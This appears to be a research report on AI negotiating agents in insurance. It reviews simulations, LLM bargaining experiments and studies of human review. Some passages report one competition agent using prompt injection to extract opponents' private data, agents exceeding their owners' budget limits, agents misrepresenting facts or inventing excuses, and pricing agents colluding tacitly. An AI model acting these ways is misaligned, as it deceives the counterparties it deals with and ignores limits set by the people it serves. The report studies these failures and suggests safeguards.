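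Insurers that often bargain with each other can also link their disputes. *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2007) showed that linking many similar bargains can discourage exaggeration. Suppose two insurers have 1,000 subrogation disputes and both know that about 200 of each insurer's cases belong in the strongest fifth. A rule could let each insurer label only 200 cases as strong, so an insurer that exaggerated a weak case would have one fewer label for a strong one. As the number of cases grows, the loss from hidden information shrinks towards zero. This works for two large insurers but not for a driver with a single neck injury, which is another reason to expect automated bargaining to work best in subrogation.

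### How underwriting differs

In the claims model, each side privately knows the worst deal it would accept. When a broker places a risk, the buyer may also know something that affects the insurer's costs. *Multi-Agent AI Architecture for Regulated Insurers* (2026) traces this point to Rothschild and Stiglitz (1976), whose *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets* showed how insurers can offer a choice of cover to sort buyers whose risks they cannot tell apart.

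In the food manufacturer's case, the underwriter was willing to cut the premium by £30,000 if the deductible rose from £250,000 to £500,000. Suppose a well-run factory group has a fire costing more than £500,000 once in 20 years, and a badly run one has such a fire once in five. The larger deductible adds £250,000 to the buyer's share of each fire, which averages £12,500 a year for the well-run group and £50,000 a year for the badly run one. The £30,000 saving is therefore worth taking only for the well-run group. The broker's reply to the offer gives the underwriter evidence about the risk, even if the broker says nothing else.

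Under this sorting, careful buyers accept less cover than they would like in order to distinguish themselves from careless ones. Rothschild and Stiglitz also found that competition may not settle on any stable set of contracts. The choice of deductible can also mislead insurers. If the manufacturer refuses the larger deductible only because it is short of cash this year, an underwriter's software agent could wrongly treat the manufacturer as a bad risk. A human broker would probably explain the reason, but a broker's agent might treat the deductible as one more number to trade and leave the explanation out.

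The buyer's legal duty to make a fair disclosure of the risk reduces the problem, as does an engineer's inspection. The insurer may also know things that the buyer does not, such as how often similar factories burn down, so negotiating over price can also be a slow way for the two sides to pool what they know.

Trading across several terms can help both sides. Suppose the underwriter asks for sprinkler tests every three months, which would cost the manufacturer £5,000 a year and reduce expected claims by £20,000. A £12,000 cut in the premium would then leave the manufacturer £7,000 better off and the insurer £8,000 better off. A sealed bid on the premium alone would not allow this trade. Six terms with five options each make 15,625 possible contracts, which software could search quickly. But to find the best one, each side has to reveal which terms it cares about. If the insurer learns that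 the tests cost only £5,000, it may offer a discount of £6,000 and keep most of the benefit.

Brokers and insurers also expect to negotiate with each other again. A broker who conceals combustible panels might save one client £50,000. If the underwriter finds out and adds £5,000 to each of the broker's next 40 quotes, the broker's other clients would pay £200,000 more in total. Repeated business can therefore encourage honesty that a single bargain would not. It can also encourage toughness, because an insurer that gives way once may face the same demand at every renewal.

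Software changes this relationship in a way the basic models leave out. An underwriter would notice if a broker asked for 30 quotes on the same factory, slightly changing its answers about the walls each time. An automated quoting service might provide all 30, and the broker's agent could learn which answer lowers the price. The insurer could limit repeated requests or send them to a person, but it would first have to recognise that they concern the same factory.

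### Insurers that use the same risk model

The bargaining models cover one deal at a time. Simulations of whole markets can include thousands of contracts, so they are better suited to studying what happens if many insurers rely on the same software. *A simulation of the insurance industry* (Heinrich, Sabuco and Farmer, 2019) studies the models that insurers use to estimate losses from catastrophes. It cites a survey of Bermuda firms in which the share using only one supplier's model rose from 39% in 2011 to 59% in 2017.

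Heinrich and colleagues simulated 20,000 properties spread over four regions. A catastrophe strikes each region about once every 33 years. Insurers decide how many properties to cover by comparing their capital with the loss a risk model predicts, and many buy reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. By design, each risk model underestimates the danger in a different region and overestimates it in the other three. The researchers divided the firms among one, two, three or four of these models. They ran every version 400 times for 4,000 simulated months, with the same catastrophes in each version.

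The table gives the number of events, across all 400 runs, in which more than 10% of firms failed.

| Risk models in use | With reinsurance | Without reinsurance |
|---|---|---|
| One | 4,212 | 4,385 |
| Two | 3,013 | 2,453 |
| Three | 1,981 | 1,686 |
| Four | 1,561 | 1,229 |

When every insurer uses the same model, they all take on too much business in the same region, and one catastrophe there can ruin many of them at once. With four models, the same catastrophe does the most damage to about a quarter of the firms. With reinsurance, moving from one model to four cut these mass failures by 63%. Sharing one model also left about 50% more properties uninsured than using four, and the market supported about 52 insurers with one model, compared with 68 with four.

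With two or more models in use, mass failures were more common with reinsurance than without it, because a reinsurer's failure could cause an insurer it covered to fail too. Halving the insurers' safety margin raised the number of mass failures in every version, to 22,486 with one model and 10,323 with four.

Diversity among the models was bound to help to some extent, because Heinrich and colleagues gave each one a different blind spot. Real suppliers may share a blind spot, and if all four used the same outdated flood map, an insurer would gain little protection when its competitors chose other suppliers. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because Heinrich and colleagues describe their results as coming from an "entirely hypothetical world" and did not fit their simulation to data from real insurers.

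This simulation does not include negotiation. Customers approach one insurer at a time and pay a market premium that falls when the industry has more capital. The results are therefore more direct evidence about the risks of shared valuation software, such as the algorithm that six syndicates use on Ki's platform, than about those of shared negotiating agents. A shared negotiating agent could cause a similar problem, for example by giving up the same flood exclusion too easily for 20 insurers at once, but the simulation does not test this.

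### A simulated Lloyd's

A second simulation comes closer to how insurers place large risks. *Exploring the Dynamics of the Specialty Insurance Market* (Olmez, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023) models a small version of Lloyd's with five syndicates and 25 brokers over 50 years. Ki and the Alan Turing Institute supported the work. A team member who was Ki's director of algorithmic underwriting calls the simulation a proof of concept in *Building an agent-based model of the Lloyd's of London market* (Tua, 2023).

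Each simulated broker asks two syndicates for a lead quote and takes the cheaper one. The syndicate that offered it becomes the lead and covers half the risk. The broker then approaches up to five followers, which compare the lead's price with their own estimate and decide how large a share to offer, usually about 10%. Each policy averages 0.1 claims a year at $3 million each, so the fair price is $300,000. The syndicates do not have this figure and set their prices from past claims, giving equal weight to their own experience and the industry's.

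Olmez and colleagues simulated four scenarios. The first had only ordinary, unconnected losses and no followers. Prices moved towards $300,000 but varied widely, and some syndicates went bankrupt. The second added catastrophes, and prices jumped after each one and then drifted back down, much as they do in the real insurance cycle. In the third, syndicates limited how much they could lose in any one region and spread their business more evenly. The fourth introduced leaders and followers. Prices stayed close to $300,000, the syndicates' results moved together, and none went bankrupt.

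The evidence for the last result is weaker than Olmez and colleagues suggest. They call it "strong quantitative justification" for the market's structure, and the abstract of the published version, *Exploring the Dynamics of the Specialty Insurance Market* (Olmez, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), credits that structure with a healthier marketplace. But the fourth scenario had no catastrophes, which cause the losses that most threaten a market whose members share risks. Syndicates whose results move together might survive small losses easily and then all suffer from the same hurricane. The team also ran the model only a limited number of times and did not fit it to market data. Ki, whose business is following lead underwriters, has an interest in the conclusion.

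The paper's description of how followers judge a price also seems to be backwards. Olmez and colleagues divide the follower's own price by the lead's and say that a result above one means the price is good. But if a follower would charge $300,000 for a risk and the lead charges $250,000, the result is 1.2 and the lead's price is too low for the follower. The code may have the ratio the right way round. If it follows the written description, the followers took larger shares of underpriced risks.

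The simulation cannot show how software would change negotiations, because the broker picks the cheapest quote and never makes a counteroffer. All the risks are alike, so buyers have nothing to conceal, and brokers choose syndicates at random instead of returning to underwriters they trust. The experiments also left out the part of the model that adjusts prices for competition. Dividing insurers into leaders and followers is a simplification too. The Lloyd's Market Association now sorts them into six types by strategy and capabilities, and distinguishes real leadership from being named first on the slip.

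## Experiments in which software agents negotiate

Language-model agents haggle, unlike the simulated brokers in the Lloyd's model, and researchers have recorded more than 200,000 controlled negotiations between them. These experiments have a large advantage over vendors' case studies because the researchers set each side's true limits, so they know what every deal was worth. Their weakness is that the agents mostly bargained over chairs, phones and freight rather than insurance.

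### Bargaining over a supply contract

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, compared nine models with the predictions of bargaining theory. In their game, a seller makes a product for $30 a unit and a retailer sells it for $60. The retailer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40, but the seller knows only that both are equally likely. For up to ten rounds, the two sides take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment, along with a message in ordinary language. Suppose demand is high and they agree on 80 units for $3,480. The retailer can expect to sell about 76 of them for $4,560, so each side makes about $1,080.

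The models came from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, with a strong, a middling and a weak one from each. In the main set of 2,160 negotiations, every model bargained with a copy of itself. The agents agreed in 98.9% of cases and captured 95.4% of the possible surplus, which is the most profit the two sides could have made together. The 84% ceiling in the sealed-bid example does not apply here, because a profitable deal exists whatever the demand and both sides know it, so hidden information need not prevent any sale. The theoretical benchmark for this game is 100%.

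However, the agents were slow, taking 2.98 rounds on average against a benchmark of 1.25. In theory, a seller who moves first should make an offer that only a high-demand retailer would accept. A refusal then reveals low demand, and the retailer's counteroffer ends the negotiation. The model sellers instead opened at an average of 60.5 units, roughly halfway between the two levels of demand. That quantity suits neither kind of retailer, so the bargaining continued.

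Liang and Xu account for this delay by multiplying each side's profit by a discount factor for every round after the first. A profit of $1,080 agreed in the third round counts as $875 if the factor is 0.9, and as $529 if it is 0.7. Across the four combinations of discount factors they tested, delay eliminated between 21% and 34% of the possible surplus. The strongest Alibaba model, Qwen3-Max, captured 98.7% of the surplus before discounting but only 50.8% after, because it took 3.75 rounds on average.

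Liang and Xu acknowledge that these losses are a stress test, since two programs can exchange three offers in seconds. The losses become real when people have to approve the offers. If an underwriter took a day over each one, three rounds would take three days. An insurer that wants prior approval at every step therefore has more reason to care about a slow negotiator than an insurer that reviews only the final terms.

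### Which side gains

Liang and Xu also ran 1,440 negotiations between the three strongest models. The table shows the buyer's average share of the surplus, along with each model's result against itself. The 59% for GPT-5.2 selling to Qwen3-Max follows from the averages they report.

| Seller's model | GPT-5.2 buys | Gemini-3-Pro buys | Qwen3-Max buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 54% | 59% |
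| Gemini-3-Pro | 43% | 54% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Max | 66% | 79% | 91% |

Qwen3-Max was the best buyer against every seller and the worst seller against every buyer. Liang and Xu call Gemini-3-Pro the strongest model in mixed pairings, partly because it averaged 67% as a buyer. But that average includes easy wins when Qwen3-Max was the seller, and Qwen3-Max never bought from itself in the mixed pairings.

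A broker's agent acts for the buyer and an underwriter's agent for the seller, so the two firms might have good reason to choose different models. Testing a model against a copy of itself could therefore mislead both. A broker that tested Qwen3-Max this way would see it win 91% of the surplus, but it would win only about 60% against other models. The exact figures will soon be out of date because all three companies keep replacing their models.

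When two models from the same company negotiated, the stronger one did better as either buyer or seller. The buyer got 35% of the surplus when GPT-5.2 sold to the smaller GPT-5-mini, and 52% when GPT-5-mini sold to GPT-5.2. As sellers, the stronger model earned $931 on average and the weaker one $680, mainly because the stronger one held out longer.

Patience had the most systematic effect on the split. Both agents knew both discount factors, and the side that lost less from waiting usually got more. Liang and Xu attribute 90% of the variation that their design explains to patience, but the design explains only about 15% of all the variation in the buyer's share, so patience accounts for about 14% of the total. The models also split the surplus more evenly than theory predicts. When the seller was much more patient, buyers got 40% of the surplus instead of the predicted 13%.

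A firm can tell its agent to be more or less patient than the firm really is. With all nine models, sellers that lose little from waiting did best when they told their agents how patient they really were. With five of the nine, buyers that lose little from waiting earned more on average when they told their agents to be less patient than that, perhaps because the agents then stopped haggling sooner. An instruction to "hold out for the best price" may therefore leave a broker's client worse off with some models, and the broker would have to test its own model to find out.

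### Agreements that lose money

The prompts told both agents to reject any contract that would lose them money. When negotiating against copies of themselves, the three strongest models never broke this rule, the middle three broke it in 0.6% of negotiations, and the weakest three broke it in 19.2%. GPT-4o-mini was the worst, at 36.2%. In most of the bad deals, the buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn from the goods. Those expected earnings are harder to work out than whether a payment covers the seller's costs.

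Liang and Xu conclude that weak models need a separate program to check the profit on each deal, while lighter monitoring is enough for strong ones. Their mixed pairings give some reason to be stricter, because three of the 1,440 deals between strong models lost money for one side, all with Qwen3-Max as the seller. At that rate, an insurer with 50,000 negotiations a year would sign about 100 such deals. A check in ordinary code costs almost nothing to run, so there is little reason to omit it, even for a strong model.

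### Warmth and planning in the MIT competition

A firm also has to decide how its agent should behave. In February 2025, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran an online competition to find out which instructions work. Walsh reports in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that entrants from more than 40 countries wrote prompts and tested them by haggling over a used lamp. The final agents then negotiated with one another over the sale of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. MIT Sloan compares the format to Robert Axelrod's tournaments of the late 1970s and early 1980s, in which programs played the Prisoner's Dilemma. According to Liang and Xu, the published study covers 182,812 negotiations and prompts from 286 people.

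Warm agents did better overall than dominant ones, mainly because they reached more deals, although many entrants had assumed that a ruthless agent would win. Dominant agents sometimes got better terms when they reached a deal, but their negotiations broke down more often. For example, an agent that gains $12,000 in 60% of its negotiations averages $7,200, while one that gains $9,000 in 90% of them averages $8,100. In the transcripts, gratitude and questions were associated with agreement, and long conversations with deadlock.

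The evidence on warmth is correlational, because people chose what to write in their prompts. Someone who thought to make an agent polite may also have thought harder about its offers. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, adds that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives and has to keep negotiating. Many injured people who need money for medical bills are in that position, so an insurer's agent might lose little by being cold to them.

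The agent that won overall worked through its goals, possible concessions and the other side's priorities before it made an offer. Human negotiators get the same advice, but a program can prepare this way for each of a thousand small claims, which no adjuster would have time to do.

One of the agents that claimed the most value tried to get its opponents to disclose private information through prompt injection, which means placing text in a message to make the other side's model follow new instructions. Insurers' software has many points of exposure to this attack because it has to read submissions, medical records and demand letters that the other side wrote. A partial defence is to keep the most sensitive figures out of the model. If an adjuster authorises $40,000, separate code can store that limit and report only whether an offer is allowed, so the agent never has the figure and cannot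 disclose it.

### Project Deal and unnoticed losses

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used real people and real belongings. The company, which makes the Claude models, recruited 69 of its employees in December 2025 and gave each a budget of $100. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. Each person's agent then advertised, haggled and closed deals on the company's chat platform, and nobody could intervene.

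Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each person's agent had an even chance of using the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The employees exchanged goods in only one version, which used Opus throughout and produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

People represented by Opus completed about two more deals than people represented by Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. Each difference was more than a tenth of the average price, which was about $20. In one extreme case, the same owner's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

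The employees hardly noticed the difference between the models, rating the fairness of Opus deals at 4.05 and Haiku deals at 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 is the midpoint. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. If each preference were decided by a coin toss, a split at least that uneven would occur about a third of the time.

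Anthropic sells both models and charges more for the better one, so the price gap is a convenient finding for it. But random assignment makes the comparison fairly strong, and the finding that people could not notice a loss does not help Anthropic sell either model. That finding also matters more for claims. These employees saw all four sets of results side by side, whereas a claimant with a neck injury sees only one settlement. If the claimant's agent obtained $7,500 and a better one would have obtained $8,500, the claimant would not know and would have no reason to appeal.

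Instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices once Anthropic controlled for the higher prices that aggressive sellers asked. This does not contradict the MIT results. The MIT entrants tested their prompts, competed to win and took part in far more negotiations, while the employees gave casual instructions about cheap goods to sell to colleagues. An effect of a few per cent would have been hard to detect in a market this small.

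### Consumer purchases and broken budgets

The gap between strong and weak agents also appears when they come from different companies. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models buy and sell cars, electronics and homes. Both agents knew the real retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which another model had estimated. Every model bargained with every other over 50 products, with five different budgets for each, which makes 20,250 negotiations if all ran.

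OpenAI's o3 got the best prices overall, and the much older GPT-3.5 got the worst. The seller's model mattered more than the buyer's. The average discount varied by 14.9 percentage points depending on the seller's model when GPT-3.5 was the buyer, but by only 2.6 points depending on the buyer's model when GPT-3.5 was the seller. If insurance worked the same way, a client would gain less from a better agent for its broker than an insurer would from a better underwriting agent, but this pattern may not hold for other products.

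Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* reports that buyers with weaker agents paid about 2% more than they would have if the agents had been evenly matched. This figure may understate the harm, because Zhu and colleagues based it on only 39 cases in which all the pairings they examined had reached a deal, which excludes any loss from failed negotiations.

Some agents ignored their owners' limits. In an example from Stanford HAI, a buyer had a budget of $500 for an iPhone that normally cost $1,000. The buyer's agent had been prompted to reject any price over the budget, but it negotiated a discount and bought the phone for $900. It may have treated the discount as success and disregarded the budget. Zhu and colleagues also found sellers that accepted less than the wholesale cost, buyers that paid more than the retail price, and pairs that kept talking without reaching a decision.

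Buyer agents with larger budgets settled sooner and got smaller discounts on the same products, even though the prompt told them to get the lowest possible price. An adjuster who tells an agent that it may pay up to $40,000 for a claim could therefore pay more than one who authorises $34,000, even if the claimant would have accepted $32,000 either way. Delegated authority in insurance is usually an upper limit of this kind. Keeping the limit in separate code, which also defends against prompt injection, should help.

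The nine models are old by the standards of late 2026, and Liang and Xu's results suggest that newer models break explicit limits much less often. The early settlements are harder to dismiss, because an agent that settles early breaks no rule, so a limit check would not catch it.

### Formal messages and free conversation

A stricter format might reduce the mistakes agents make in open conversation. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, tested this with a trade over two issues, each divided into 100 units. In the basic version, one agent gets two points for each unit of the first issue and one point for each unit of the second, and the other agent's values are reversed. Together they score 400 points if each takes all of the issue it values more, but only 300, or 75% of the maximum, if they split both issues equally.

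Two small Llama models from Meta each ran 30 trials under three conditions. In the first, the agents simply talked. In the second, they had to send formal offers, acceptances and refusals. The third added a program that checked every message against the rules and returned invalid ones to the sender.

| Share of maximum points, when agents agreed | Free conversation | Formal messages | Formal messages with checks |
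|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.3% | 75.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 76.1% | 83.5% | 82.8% |

In free conversation, both models did little better than an equal split. They seem to have missed most of the benefit of trading one issue for another, which is the main reason to let agents negotiate several insurance terms at once. Formal messages clearly helped only the larger model. The checks made both models' results more consistent, but with 30 trials per condition, the small differences in the averages could be due to chance.

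All the trials with formal messages ended in agreement, compared with 90% and 93% in free conversation. Part of the gap was measurement error. Albayaydh and Zhao read the smaller model's three failed conversations and found that two had ended in agreement, but in words their software did not recognise. An insurer would face the same difficulty with a claimant who writes "fine, let's do that" and then asks a question about the deductible.

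Liang and Xu also removed ordinary language from their game, and the agreement rate fell from 98.9% to 96.4%. Their agents had already been sending formal offers alongside the messages, so the two experiments are compatible. Formal offers make it clear what each side has proposed, and conversation seems to help the sides find terms they both like, so the best design may well use both.

In a companion experiment, three agents submitted sealed bids for an item. The winner paid the second-highest bid, so no agent could do better than to bid what the item was worth to it. The agent with the highest value, 90, won every time with both models, so a firm that looked only at who won would have seen no difference between them. Llama 4 Scout bid exactly 90 in all 30 trials. Llama 3.1 8B did so once, and its other bids ranged from 75 to 100. If a rival had valued the item at 95 and bid that much, the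 bid of 100 would have won at a loss.

### Language models against purpose-built negotiators

Software can bargain over a price without a language model. In *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026), nine purpose-built programs negotiated freight rates in a simulated market. Each shipper bargained with every carrier at once, and a matching procedure then decided which deals went ahead. A carrier could agree on a price and still lose the load to a cheaper rival, much as an underwriter can quote and not win the business.

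One of the strongest programs, an optimiser, uses the other side's past offers to estimate how likely that side is to accept a given price, then weighs that chance against the profit. Suppose an insurer's limit on a claim is $40,000 and the program estimates that the insurer will save $3,000 if the offer is rejected and the haggling continues. An offer of $30,000 with a 40% chance of acceptance is worth 40% of $10,000 plus 60% of $3,000, or $5,800. An offer of $34,000 with a 70% chance is worth $5,100, so the program offers $30,000.

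De Avila-Armenta and colleagues then entered nine language models, one at a time, alongside three of these programs. Each model played both roles for 40 simulated days. Against the optimiser and a program that had learned to imitate it, the language models lost 32 of 36 comparisons by a statistically significant margin and won none. Against a simple program with fixed rules, they lost ten of 18 and won four.

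The result is better evidence about cheap models than about good ones, because the language models had between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters and ran on a single workstation with one fixed prompt. The largest DeepSeek model made almost no deals because it took longer than the 90-second limit to reply. Another DeepSeek model forfeited a negotiation because it made the same mistake three times in a row, putting a price in a field that should have been empty. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters made the highest average profit of any shipper, $1,264 a day, but its lead was not statistically significant. All four researchers also work for Freight Technologies, a company that develops negotiation software.

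Still, a program that only calculates prices is fast, cheap and easy to audit, and persuasion has no effect on it. Such a program may be enough for a subrogation claim in which two insurers disagree only about the price of a bumper. A language model could read the documents and write the letters while the simpler program set the figures.

The tournament also showed that a high success rate can be misleading. Carriers that used the fixed rules won a load 93% of the time in a balanced market but lost an average of $46 a day. A program that had learned by practising alone won loads 62% of the time in that market, but only 16% when shippers were scarce and carriers had to compete for them. The success rate that Laird Assessors gives for its chatbot is similarly hard to interpret, because an agent can settle almost anything if it concedes enough.

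Studies comparing agents with people give mixed results. *PieArena* (2026) drew on 167 human sessions at a business school and more than 25,000 negotiations by language-model agents, and reports that the best models performed at the level of MBA students. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) had 216 people, several leading language models and purpose-built statistical agents play the same games. People and language models gained about the same overall, while the statistical agents gained the most by making aggressive proposals that others often rejected. An earlier study, *LLM Rationalis?*, was less favourable to the models. The four it tested opened near the extremes of the possible range and did not adapt to their bargaining power as people did, and more capable models did not negotiate better. That last finding fits poorly with the later experiments,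 a difference that may be due to newer models or different scoring methods.

### Pricing agents that keep prices high

When several insurers' agents quote for the same customers, they may learn not to compete very hard. Economists call this tacit collusion if the firms never agree to do it. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues showed that simple learning programs can learn to collude this way by trial and error. The programs set prices repeatedly in a simulated market, could not communicate and were not told to collude. They learned to charge more than the competitive price. When a rival cut its price, they punished it by cutting their own, then gradually returned to the higher price.

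For example, two insurers might split 1,000 customers a month equally. Each policy costs them £800 and sells for £1,000, so each insurer earns £100,000 a month. If one cuts its price to £950 and takes every customer, it earns £150,000 that month. But if the other responds and both charge £850 for the next three months, each earns only £25,000 a month. Over the four months, the insurer that cut its price earns £225,000, when it could have earned £400,000 by keeping its price at £1,000.

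Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found similar behaviour in language models in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*. Their agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level, again without any instruction to collude. Concern about starting a price war seems to have been one reason. Apparently harmless changes to the prompt's wording affected how high the prices went, so an insurer could influence its market prices through wording that its legal department would see no reason to question.

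This is a greater risk for standard policies than for large negotiated ones. A program can punish a price cut only if it can detect it, and insurers can watch one another's car insurance prices on comparison websites. The price of the food manufacturer's policy depends on private facts about its factories, and a competing insurer may never learn the final terms. However, brokers see many insurers' quotes, and a shared system that negotiated for several insurers would have access to them too.

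### Applying the results to insurance

None of these experiments appears to have used an insurance task. The freight market is the closest match, since many suppliers compete for each customer, but the parties there negotiate only a price. Such results apply best to claims where only the amount is unsettled, such as the value of a written-off car, and less well when an agent has to negotiate what an insurance contract means.

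In four of Liang and Xu's contracts, GPT-4o-mini gave the price of one unit where the total payment should have been. The researchers could correct these errors because they knew what the figures had to mean. A similar confusion could arise if a broker's agent and an underwriter's agent agreed on "a deductible of £500,000" without specifying whether it applied to each loss or to the year as a whole. If the manufacturer had three large fires in a year, it would bear £1.5 million under the first reading and £500,000 under the second. Even if the agents read the term differently, both would record a successful negotiation at the same premium, and a program that checked only the figures would find that they matched.

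The insurer would also find it hard to check whether such a deal was profitable. A unit in the supply game always cost $30, but the cost of a policy is an estimate of future claims, and it changes with every clause the agents alter.

The experiments also scored each deal as soon as it ended, while an insurance error can stay hidden for years. Suppose an agent gives up a flood exclusion on 50 policies to close them faster, and each policy then has a 1% chance a year of a £1 million flood claim. The concession costs the insurer an expected £500,000 a year. But if the properties are far enough apart to flood independently, there is a 60% chance of no claim in the first year, and the agent's results would then show more deals and no losses. Training the next version on those results would teach it to give up more exclusions.

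The largest difference between these experiments and insurance negotiations is in what an agent must disclose. Zhu and colleagues told buyers to keep their budgets private, as most negotiators would. In insurance, a broker's agent may hide the highest premium its client would pay, but it must disclose combustible panels in the client's factory walls. The agent would have to keep these two kinds of information separate throughout a conversation, and these experiments don't score that ability.

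Negotiating agents sometimes give false information. In Liang and Xu's game, retailers with high demand posed as retailers with low demand to get a better price, in about 14% of their turns on average. Theory predicts some of this behaviour, and in the supply game it counts as skill, but a broker's agent that presented a dangerous factory as a safe one would be doing much the same thing. Agents can also invent facts without any motive. In Project Deal, an agent arranging for its owner to spend a day with a colleague's dog said that it had replied late because it was busy moving into a new home. That was harmless, but if an agent filled a gap in a submission with a date for a sprinkler test that never took place, the client could lose its cover.

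## Studies of how well people review automated decisions

How much a human check helps against such mistakes depends partly on how consistent the reviewer's own judgement would be without the software.

### How much underwriters and adjusters disagree

In *Noise* (2021), Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein describe a test of how much an insurance company's employees differed when judging the same case. Executives wrote realistic case files. From these, 48 underwriters who specialised in financial risks, such as fraud against banks, set premiums, and 68 claims adjusters estimated what claims would eventually cost. Each employee judged two or three cases alone, without knowing the purpose of the exercise. For each pair of employees with the same case, the researchers divided the difference between the two figures by the average of those figures.

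The median difference was 55% for underwriters and 43% for adjusters. Most of the company's executives had guessed 10% or less. At 55%, one underwriter might quote $9,500 and another $16,700 for the same risk. At 43%, one adjuster might expect a claim to cost $8,000 and another $12,400. These mistakes do not cancel out, because the company loses customers when it overprices policies and loses money when it underprices them. One senior executive estimated that inconsistent underwriting cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

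Other accounts of the audit differ slightly. Kahneman, probably from memory, put the figure for claims at about 58% in an interview quoted in Conversable Economist's *Bias has been overestimated at the expense of noise* (2019). strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* describes the 43% as a difference in payouts, but the adjusters estimated costs, and the final payouts would also depend on the negotiation. The audit produced only 199 judgments, all at one company, from people who could not call a broker or ask a colleague. Even so, the gap between 10% and 55% is too large for these details to explain.

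Nobody knew the right price for any case, so the audit could measure only how much people disagreed. This also limits what a reviewer can do. If the software values a neck injury at $10,000 and the adjuster would have said $12,000, the difference is weak evidence that the software is wrong, because two competent adjusters often differ by more. An adjuster can recognise a misread date or a deduction taken twice much more reliably than a valuation that is 15% too low.

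Software, by contrast, tends to make the same error repeatedly. *Beyond the Binary Gender Bias in LLM Evaluated Insurance Claims* (2026) warns that a biased language model would apply its bias to every claim. A reviewer who sees one claim at a time could miss this, as with Colossus.

### Whether people improve on the software

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. The table gives the average differences in standard deviations so that results in different units can be compared.

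| People and AI together, compared with | Average difference |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, when choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| The better of the two, when creating something | +0.19 (could be chance) |
| The better of the two, where people were better than AI | +0.46 |
| The better of the two, where AI was better than people | −0.54 |

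In one of the experiments, the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI's help, which was still worse than the AI alone. People identified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI's help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves.

A vendor that shows adjusters doing better with its software than without it has therefore made the easier comparison. An insurer deciding whether to keep its reviewers needs to compare the reviewed results with the software's unreviewed results. As valuation software improves, routine car claims may resemble the hotel review task more than the bird task. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average, although many underwriting tools supply both.

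The results varied greatly between experiments, and the AI systems tested are now old. The averages also reflect only what the researchers scored. An insurer might accept a few more small mistakes if its reviewers prevented one £1 million mistake, and an accuracy score would not show that benefit.

People can also improve the results when the software is better at the task than they are. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether cases met the requirements for a default judgment, which a court can grant when a defendant does not respond. Working alone, they did worse than the AI on every requirement. With its help, they did better than the AI on most requirements and caught most of its mistakes. This task is closer to checking a demand package for missing documents than to valuing an injury, because the reviewer can see from the page whether the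 software was right.

### When reviewers accept errors or overrule good advice

No published experiment appears to have tested underwriters or adjusters as the reviewers. *Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique* (2026) calls human review "proven effective" in other fields, but its examples from medicine and law are mostly rules that require a professional to check the output, rather than evidence that the professional finds the errors.

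In *Putting a Human in the Loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) let people delegate a prediction to either an algorithm or an equally accurate person. People chose the algorithm 66% of the time, and the share rose by 7 percentage points if they could adjust its recommendations. But they were less likely to intervene when the recommendations were least accurate, and the option to adjust made the final decisions less accurate overall. Similarly, an insurer's staff might stop objecting to a settlement program once they could override it, but rarely do so when an override was needed. Sele and Chugunova expect the effect to depend on the context, including the reviewers' expertise and whether they can examine the information the algorithm used.

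In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions while labelling data. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work, and people with a favourable view of AI also corrected fewer. *Bias in the Loop* (2025), which appears to report the same experiment, found that attitudes to AI predicted success better than demographic factors did. If adjusters can approve an offer with one click but have to write a paragraph to reject it, they will probably approve more offers.

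Professionals may do better than these participants. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not, though these counts are approximate because its breakdown of the nine adds up to ten. All four studies that found no bias used experts on tasks that fitted their work. The studies that found bias mostly used paid online volunteers or unfamiliar tasks, and the effect was much weaker among experts doing their own jobs. An underwriter reviewing a quote is an expert on a familiar task, but one who has to approve 50 quotes a day may have as much reason to hurry as a volunteer paid by the task.

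Expert reviewers such as judges often overrule software. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on courts, cites a trial of a risk tool in which judges followed its recommendation 70% of the time. In another study, only some judges outperformed the algorithm. A third study found that an offender's age, race, employment and marital status all predicted when judges departed from the software's advice. A high override rate therefore does not prove that review is good. An adjuster who changes 30% of the software's figures could be correcting its mistakes or reintroducing the inconsistency that Kahneman and colleagues measured.

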